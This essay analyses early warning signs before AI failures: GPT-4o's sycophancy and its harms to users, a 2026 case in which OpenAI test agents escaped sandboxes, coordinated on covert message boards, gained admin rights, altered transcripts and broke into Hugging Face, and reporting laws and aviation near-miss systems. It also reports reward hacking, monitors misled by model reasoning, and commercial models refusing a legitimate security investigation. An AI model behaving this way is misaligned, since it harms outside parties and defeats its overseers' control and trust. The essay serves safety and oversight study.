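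Nobody knows how much of the harm sycophancy caused. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill without a chatbot, and the estimate has no comparison group. In an earlier study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may harm people, or people who are already struggling may use ChatGPT more.

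Sycophancy was also common outside ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When members of an online forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that users would trust it and spend more time with it (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its protections for younger users (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

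### What OpenAI changed

The most relevant promise in OpenAI's May account was to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is a rough measurement or testers' impressions. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

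Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI kept these promises. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. In June 2025, OpenAI did withdraw an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. OpenAI mentions no launch that it stopped because of testers' impressions, although a company has little reason to announce an update it never released.

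Commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### A dismissed warning or a lucky impression?

OpenAI concluded that the testers' impressions "were hinting at something important" and that it should have paid closer attention. On this reading, people with the right expertise saw the problem in time and their managers overruled them. The signal passed the first of the three filters, surveillance, and probably stopped at the second, mentality, because managers trusted measurements over impressions. The third, power, may also have contributed, since the objection threatened a version that increased use.

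Hindsight bias could also explain the testers' success. Their job is to find faults, so they may think most new versions are slightly off. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, and it has not disclosed how many of them testers also had doubts about. If they had doubts about all five, this warning looks prescient only because people have forgotten the others.

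The precision formula used earlier for social media posts shows how much this matters. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault and testers object to 80 percent of the faulty ones.

| Share of good updates that testers also object to | Chance that an update they object to is faulty |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 47 percent |
| 50 percent | 15 percent |
| 80 percent | 10 percent |

In the last row, testers object to good and faulty updates equally often, so an objection provides no information. That is why the Slack channel matters. If testers named sycophancy as HH's fault before the launch, they predicted the specific failure, which a habit of complaining vaguely would not explain.

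OpenAI could have asked the testers for the replies that bothered them, then counted how often HH and the previous version produced similar ones. This check might have taken a day, and users would have kept the previous version in the meantime, though nobody has disclosed how long before the launch the testers spoke up. For a product with 500 million weekly users, even a 15 percent chance of a serious fault would justify a day's delay, but not abandoning every update that a tester dislikes.

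The testers' notes on all five updates would show how often testers raised concerns and no problem followed. OpenAI could publish that count, or the states' lawsuits might make the notes public.

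## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, a year after the sycophancy update, OpenAI staff again noticed something wrong before it did serious harm. This time they had more than an impression, because they saw AI agents exchanging messages through a channel that nobody had set up for them and reaching the internet without permission. The experiments continued, and between 11 and 13 July hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

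Two accounts of these events appeared on 26 August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI, which lists dated signals going back to April. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote it after six days on OpenAI's premises.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models exploit security flaws. Each agent receives software with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes that should have cut them off from the internet and from one another. It also switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure everything the models could do. But the sandboxes relied on a shared internal service for installing software, and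 most of the early signals came from that service.

### What staff noticed before the break-in

The last column of the table counts the days to 11 July, when agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production servers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Did staff notice at the time? | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent stored a file of its own in the shared service, the first known case | Not reported | 82 days |
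| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet and failed | Not reported | 64 days |
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents | Not reported | 60 days |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | Yes, and a team also saw the message board | 46 days |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the shared service | Not until 5 July | 15 days |
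| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | Yes, but staff let the evaluation continue | 14 days |
| 5 July | Staff investigated a crash that the agents' heavy traffic had caused | Yes, and they repaired the service | 6 days |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Not reported | 3 days |
| 10 July | An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and shared them | Not reported | 1 day |

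The behaviour began with tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it couldn't open them because it had no internet access. It kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break through the shared service. Four days later another agent needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for the service.

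In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also observed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, whom the team told, or what the team decided.

The next signal set off an alarm, and on 27 June responders traced the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run. Agents in the run were using the shared service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. They apparently didn't discover that agents had gained administrator rights over the service the evening before.

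Responders discovered this on 5 July, after the service had crashed. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to its supplier. Evaluations of hacking ability resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not then know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

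The repair fixed the software but did not change the agents. The main attacking model had been in training while agents had the message board and the forbidden internet access, so it may have learned to look for both. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw, and by that evening they had a new message board.

The stray file in April was hardly a usable signal, since nobody had a reason to look for it. The late-May observation is a better starting point because people saw agents breaking an explicit rule. Counting from then gives a lead time of 46 days. Requiring a formal alert and an investigation shortens it to 14 days, and requiring proof of a serious compromise shortens it to six. All three leave ample time to stop a test. When OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, its responders began doing so about five and a half hours after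 an alert.

The early responses would also have taken little effort. In May, the team could have assigned someone to read the transcripts and remove the impossible tasks. In June, on-call staff could have paused one evaluation, and in July, managers could have kept it paused until somebody explained why the agents were cooperating. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pause would have slowed research somewhat but would not have delayed a launch.

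### Did agents probe Hugging Face from 13 May?

According to OpenAI, one agent in a training run searched Hugging Face for the missing protein file on 13 May. The run allowed some internet access, and after searching elsewhere the agent guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face. It searched there with a user's access token that was already public. The agent had no right to use the token, but it was looking for one file, not for weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. Some reports describe something much larger and date the start of the campaign against Hugging Face as early as this. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, wrote that OpenAI's agents began probing the platform's user accounts and infrastructure that day.

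The events of 26 May fit Cross's description more closely. Agents in another experiment used exposed tokens to write to Hugging Face, created a repository and requested access to two restricted datasets. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, but that attack began in a similar way on 10 July, when agents again collected exposed credentials and asked for restricted data.

In nuclear safety terms, the May activity was a precursor. If anyone at OpenAI had noticed it, they could have emailed Hugging Face a list of the exposed tokens. That might not have prevented the break-in, since the July agents found their 14 credentials in a public dataset, but it would have given Hugging Face a reason to look for other exposed credentials.

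### Signals in the training data

Other signals went unnoticed because nobody was measuring them. After the break-in, OpenAI's researchers reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of past training and evaluation runs. During one training run used to produce the main attacking model, the overall rate at which agents communicated without permission stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

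A manager watching only the total would have seen nothing unusual. Counts of nuclear precursors have the same weakness. Any count of agents' misbehaviour needs a measure of severity beside it, and someone has to define "severe" before the trend appears.

Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also became more common as training went on, partly because of how the agents were rewarded. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original and copied it, and training rewarded it for a correct answer. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, treats this as evidence that OpenAI may have inadvertently reinforced the behaviour behind the break-in. One case doesn't show how much training contributed overall, but the rising rate of probing also suggests that it played a part.

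Impossible tasks were an even better predictor. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym. These made up 22 percent of the tasks, but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. The relative chance that an unsolved task came up there was

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved. The chance of joining the board could also rise with the amount of reasoning an agent did. An agent that had worked for a long time on a task nobody had ever solved was therefore a natural one to inspect.

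OpenAI calculated these figures afterwards, but some of the information was available earlier. ExploitGym's developers had estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs might be impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the cases of 8 and 12 May had started with impossible tasks. A rule that stopped an agent after a certain amount of fruitless work would not have depended on a theory about message boards.

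### The scale of the attack and the limits of the evidence

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board in July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

Six hours after the first message, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages on the board. Agents took on roles, handed out assignments and asked others to risk failing their own tasks for an experiment. When one of them extracted data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July, many of the others stopped what they were doing. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. Less than 13 hours after agents could first run commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

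An attack this fast leaves people little time to respond, but the preparations were common enough for a small random check to find. Suppose OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents and 533 of them were using the board before the attack. A random sample of 100 transcripts would have had an 83 percent chance of including at least one from those agents, because 1 − (1 − 533/30,000)¹⁰⁰ is about 0.83. A sample that small would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's break-ins, which were far rarer. Each OpenAI transcript was also extremely long, so an AI model would have had to do most of the reading and recognise signs of the preparations.

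The agents' goal was also unusual. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to calculate the answers, but wrongly assumed the scorer would check their method. Someone who expected agents to steal answers might have protected the answers and still missed the agents' attempts to learn about the scorer.

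METR's figures for July are well supported. The agents in its roughly 1,300 transcripts produced over 95 percent of the activity on the main board, though the transcripts record only a little over 90 percent of it because many have gaps. The investigators had much less evidence about the warnings. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and almost every transcript dated from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one from before the service was replaced on 6 July. The agreed scope excluded the events of May, how training produced the behaviour, and OpenAI's handling of the alerts.

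The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't question the main model, which the company had locked away. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to get through the transcripts, and could not rule out that it misled them. Agents had also altered some of the transcripts, which weakens logs as evidence.

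The account of late May and 27 June therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's own report, which METR did not see before publication. Several researchers partly confirmed it, telling METR that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, as other companies' agents have. They didn't say when they had learned of this. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, so more of its internal records may become public.

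### Hugging Face's own alert

Hugging Face also had a warning system, and it partly worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes software that uses language models to sort through security records and separate real signals from everyday noise. The system flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals, none of which revealed it alone.

A calculation shows why connecting signals helps. Suppose that on any day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an intruder is inside the network, and that three kinds of odd event are each 20 times as likely when an intruder is present. If the events are independent, each one that occurs multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 20.

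| Odd events seen on the same day | Chance of an intrusion |
|---|---|
| None of the three checked yet | 0.01 percent |
| One | 0.2 percent |
| Two | 4 percent |
| Three | 44 percent |

These numbers are invented. An engineer could reasonably ignore any one of the events but should investigate immediately if all three occur. If a routine software update explains all three, however, they count as one signal, and multiplying their numbers gives a false alarm.

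Hugging Face's software detected the attack, which took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That change suggests the warning was slow to reach staff, although Hugging Face doesn't say so. Even a prompt alert would have come after the intrusion began, so it could only have limited the damage.

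Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. The attack had weakened by then because many agents, including its main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs but doesn't know why. Neither company's warnings seem to have caused the agents to stop.

After the attack, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own computers, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A company that plans to use AI for urgent investigations should check beforehand that the model's safeguards will not block the work.

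On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that a swarm of autonomous agents had attacked it, and that the system behind them appeared to be built on tools for security research. OpenAI had repaired the damage from its own security-testing agents ten days earlier. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The announcement was a strong clue, yet nobody who could interpret it seems to have connected it at first with the events of June. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after a new alert about its own systems led investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials.

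### What people outside OpenAI knew

Outsiders had good reason to expect some kind of misbehaviour. METR's frontier risk report of 19 May 2026 included 44 incidents and found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. This describes the agents of 8 and 12 May fairly well. When METR published the report, the first message on OpenAI's board was a week old, but METR's readers could not have known about it.

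OpenAI's records contained more evidence. By 16 October 2026, the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month. If OpenAI had published these cases as they happened, whether or not the law required it to, outsiders would have had much stronger reason to worry about its tests. But it may have found some of them only when it searched its records after the break-in, in which case the evidence existed in June but no one had received it as a warning.

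METR's 44 incidents and OpenAI's 19 can't be converted into rates, because nobody has published how many tasks the agents carried out in total. Both counts also depend on where people looked. The incidents were evidence that agents sometimes break rules when a task is too hard, but they couldn't show whether OpenAI's agents were more dangerous in June than in April, or whether one particular test needed watching.

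### Was the break-in foreseeable?

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the event a classic failure to isolate systems from each other. The agents had separate sandboxes, but they could all reach a shared component with network access. Engineers have known for more than 30 years that sandboxes fail, so they normally add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage.

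One view is that OpenAI needed no weak signals, because a competent designer would have assumed from the start that the agents would escape. OpenAI replies that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time and that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. This reply is only partly convincing, because a second barrier is meant to protect against unknown flaws, and the test was measuring the agents' skill at exploiting flaws.

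Some parts of the break-in were easier to foresee than others. By late May, agents had already escaped their restrictions. They had also misused outsiders' credentials, although OpenAI doesn't mention anyone noticing that at the time. There was much less reason to expect hundreds of agents to work together for days, and almost none to expect them to target Hugging Face's production servers.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was surprised by the event even after OpenAI had announced it. Before visiting the company, Cotra had assumed that either a few agents broke out separately or one agent started several helpers, and that they were trying to steal answers. Cotra also had not expected agents to sacrifice their own chances for the group. Since a specialist in AI risk misjudged this much with the outcome already known, it seems unfair to blame on-call staff for not imagining it in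 June.

But Cotra was an outsider and had not seen what those staff saw. That surprise shows that public information gave a poor picture of the danger. It is weaker evidence about what was foreseeable to staff who had traced an alert to agents using an unauthorised message board. They didn't need to predict the size of the attack to decide to stop a test of hacking ability when its agents were moving around the company's network.

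Hindsight also makes the path to July look much straighter than it was, because the table of signals earlier in this section lists events that OpenAI's investigators identified with the outcome in mind. Staff are known to have noticed only three of these signals at the time, and a fourth, the agents' administrator rights, nine days late. Different people may have noticed each one.

OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts were false alarms. A large research network probably produces many reports of suspicious activity, most of them caused by faulty software or a colleague's experiment. If on-call staff had dealt with 200 in the previous month, all of them false alarms, ignoring another would be understandable.

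This objection is weaker for 27 June than it first appears. The responders investigated the alert and found the real cause, so it should be compared with other alerts that turned out to come from agents using an unauthorised channel to move through the network. There were probably far fewer of these than of alerts in general. By 5 July the comparison group was smaller still, because staff had proof that agents had taken control of an internal service.

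The evidence shows that by 27 June staff had a good reason to pause the evaluation, and that by 7 July managers had a very good reason not to restart it. It doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. The May observation is harder to judge without knowing what the team saw and how often researchers saw similar things.

### Normalisation of deviance

People can also notice a warning sign and stop treating it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any such damage, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers gradually accepted it as a normal and manageable risk. Vaughan found that the engineers had mostly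 followed NASA's rules, and that their idea of what was acceptable had changed through a series of reasonable steps.

Some of this applies to OpenAI. The company says that cheating on tasks is a common problem in training and that all leading models do it. Researchers who see agents cheat every day may regard a message board as one more clever trick. The agents' internet use in May had caused no known harm, which would have made it easier to let the evaluation continue in June. After the crash in July, staff repaired the service and resumed the tests within two days.

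But normalisation requires a group to see the same deviation repeatedly and grow used to it. NASA's engineers did so over several years and a series of formal reviews. Only about six weeks passed between OpenAI's late-May observation and the restart on 7 July, and the leaders in charge of incident response could hardly have grown used to the message board, because they did not know about it.

Vaughan's book also describes structural secrecy, which explains more of what happened. The division of work in an organisation can keep people from learning what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. At OpenAI, a research team or some other internal group knew one part in May, on-call responders knew another in June, and the people repairing the service in July treated the problem mainly as a security flaw. OpenAI observes that agents' behaviour may not fit the usual categories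 of safety or security incident. Babcock & Wilcox had a similar problem before the Three Mile Island accident, when an engineer's warning circulated inside the company without reaching the plants.

The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. An organisation that has grown used to a danger needs outsiders or a fixed rule about when to stop, while one whose knowledge is scattered needs a shared record and someone who reads all of it. To decide between the two diagnoses, an investigator would have to know why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, and OpenAI has not published their reasons. Normalisation would be the better explanation if the staff wrote that agents did this all the time, and secrecy would be if they had never heard of the May observation.

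### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI's new rules address both problems. The company is extending its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which had focused mainly on internal coding agents, and aims to cover all work in which a model uses tools. Staff should get a notification within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. OpenAI is also deciding which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop the work.

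The most important change is that on-call teams should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. On 27 June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to establish that the alert was false. The rule is a sensible way to treat an ambiguous signal when pausing causes little disruption.

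The rule to pause work over unresolved problems depends on people following it. OpenAI writes only that its teams are expected to pause the work, and that it is still building a system to end evaluations when nobody answers a page. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story about the technical report, states instead that the pause will be automatic.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's systems. At 14:43 agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and at 17:37 responders began to stop the evaluation. If notifying staff and reaching a decision had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have started at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

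OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, which would have been enough time to act. But the company's engineers designed the system after studying this attack, so an incident they had not seen would be a harder test. Monitors that read reasoning can also accept a model's mistaken arguments, as Anthropic's did when they missed one of the break-ins by its models.

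The new rule will be hard to keep if the monitors raise too many false alarms. Suppose each alert about an evaluation leads to a six-hour pause and the pauses don't overlap. Ten alerts a month would stop the evaluation for 60 hours, or about 8 percent of the time. A hundred would stop it for 600 hours, or 83 percent, and researchers would soon press for a higher threshold or a quicker way to dismiss alerts. OpenAI has not published how many alerts the new system produces or how many are false.

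## Reporting rules and the proposed US warning council

OpenAI's new alert rules can stop its own experiments, but they don't prompt Google or Anthropic to look for the same behaviour. In the summer of 2026 each company held part of the evidence that agents were escaping their tests, and nobody was responsible for combining it. Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, proposed that the federal government do this. Her proposal appeared in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) on 25 August, a day before OpenAI and METR published their accounts of the Hugging Face break-in.

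### A weekly council

Technical leaders from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would meet top US intelligence and security officials every week. They would review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities in proprietary and open-weight models, along with intelligence about systems in China and elsewhere. They would then work out the most dangerous plausible explanation for these signals, and how the government should act immediately in case it is true.

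Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most plausible scenarios, with the evidence for and against them, the gaps in what the council knows, and steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or brief the president on the gravest risks. Easterly thinks the council needs no new agency or law, because CISA had already brought AI companies, infrastructure operators and officials together in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Easterly believes that group lacked a regular schedule and somebody who had to act on its findings.

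The plan addresses all three filters that stop weak signals. Pooling records widens the surveillance filter, the question makes people consider a story they might otherwise reject, and having a named official makes bad news harder to suppress. But the question also biases people toward alarm, because almost any handful of signals fits some frightening story. A story with five uncertain steps, each 60 percent likely given the ones before, has only about an 8 percent chance of being true, even if it is coherent. Listing the evidence against each scenario should help, as would starting with inexpensive checks, which Ansoff recommended. Easterly supports the plan with a list of missed warnings before the September 11 attacks, the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. Like other such lists, it omits warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

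The events of 2026 suggest a more practical problem, which is that a council can combine only what its members know. If the council had existed in May, it would have met about six times between when OpenAI first saw the message board and the attack on Hugging Face, and twice after the alert of 27 June. Yet even in July, the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not know about the board, so the company's representative probably couldn't have mentioned it. Anthropic's representative couldn't have mentioned the January break-in either, because nobody had read the transcript.

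Secrecy is another weakness. The engineers who would need to check their own networks might not have clearance to read the assessment, so the council would also have to issue plain notices that anyone running a similar system could use.

Some companies already exchange information. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covers exploitable flaws, attempts to gain access to or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement has no separate category for agents that misbehave unprompted, and it is unclear how the companies use it. On 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported plans for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information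 about security vulnerabilities. That would help defenders fix software, but reporting a vulnerability is different from reporting that an agent went looking for one.

### What the law collects

Companies also have some legal duties to report. The table takes its definitions from Sidhu and colleagues' comparison and its deadlines from Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Near misses |
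|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or from losing control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only the deception case |
| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Only the deception case |
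| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" for the most powerful general-purpose models | No |

According to Hennis (2026) in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, a code of practice that OpenAI signed turns the EU's wording into reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Illinois has passed a law much like New York's RAISE Act. An earlier version of the New York act would have covered only incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did a billion dollars of damage.

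*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet their threshold. The wording of SB 53 suggests why. Nobody died or was injured, and the statute reserves "catastrophic" for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

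The deception clause comes closest to covering the incident, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls for days and altered some of their transcripts. The clause exempts deception that a test is designed to elicit, but OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at hacking, not at deceiving OpenAI, so the exemption might not have applied. It would have been harder to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the standard in these state laws.

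OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the company had to report it. The attack doesn't obviously fit any of the EU AI Act's four kinds of harm. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. GovAI adds that EU law doesn't require an outside investigation or make developers share what they learn with one another.

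A smaller episode shows the gap more clearly. On 5 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Reuters report that its agents had used public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. Reuters also reported that company officials had known for weeks. Hennis finds that posts on an abandoned wiki almost certainly do not meet the EU definition. But an unauthorised message board had preceded the attack on Hugging Face, so another developer would have had good reason to want to know about the wiki posts. OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

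Without a duty to report, companies choose when to disclose an incident and whom to tell. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

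### The federal steps of October 2026

In early October, after Anthropic disclosed its agents' visa applications, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It warned companies that it would not tolerate delayed notification (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it did not hold its first official meeting until 15 October, and a White House account of that meeting mentions no discussion of new laws or rules. The demand therefore put political pressure on developers but added no legal penalty.

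The task force adopted its charter at the meeting. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the charter gives it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build the system through which companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On 12 November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards, according to an administration spokesperson cited in The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

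On 16 October, the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and Easterly's former agency, CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. It defines a control incident as significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that stops short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

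In OpenAI's records, an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May was probably a near miss. When agents succeeded later that month, that was probably a control incident. A chatbot that misbehaves because an attacker slipped it hidden instructions doesn't count, since somebody instructed it. The agencies also advise companies to limit communication between agents to intended channels, and to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the companies' security settings. OpenAI's shared software service failed on both points.

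The practices include notifying the government, and Hoefer describes channels for sharing both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. But the practices are voluntary, and the agencies left a severity scale for future work, so each company must decide which actions are "significant". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting, also lists sharing incident information as future work.

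Michael's system could supply much of what Easterly's council would discuss. Producing a weekly assessment and requiring an official to act on it would be separate decisions. Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which ran the group Easterly wants to build on, has no visible place in the task force.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

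A rule that requires reports only after serious harm leaves most of the evidence unreported. If one near miss in 300 turns into a serious accident, about 300 near misses will have happened by the time a regulator receives its first report, and any of them might have revealed the same fault. Near-miss reports would also help answer how often a signal leads to harm, which foresight researchers have not established. Hoefer notes that such reports could show which events look alarming in a test but rarely progress toward harm.

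GovAI's brief, published in September 2026, recommends seven reforms. The table's right-hand column matches six of them with events from earlier that year.

| Proposed reform | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's agent that tried to break out on 8 May |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Anthropic's break-ins, all of which happened during tests |
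| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI kept the events of May outside METR's review |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Many transcripts of the July attack had gaps |
| Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI repaired its software service in July but restarted the tests without dealing with the agents' behaviour |

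The remaining reform is a trial of safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. All seven reforms depend on companies noticing their own near misses. A legal duty to report might make companies look harder for near misses or give them a reason not to.

### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

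The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. It offered some immunity, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could ground them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead, in what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported it within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. This gives pilots a strong personal reason to report honest mistakes.

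The system has taken in more than two million reports since 1976, and in recent years about 100,000 a year. American airlines have gone years at a time without a fatal crash, so investigators who waited for one would have had very little to study. As with Yellow Cards, publicity affects who reports, so the totals don't measure how dangerous flying is. No comparable system ran without the immunity, so it is unclear how many near-miss reports the immunity brought in. The switch to NASA suggests that immunity alone was not enough and that it mattered who received the reports.

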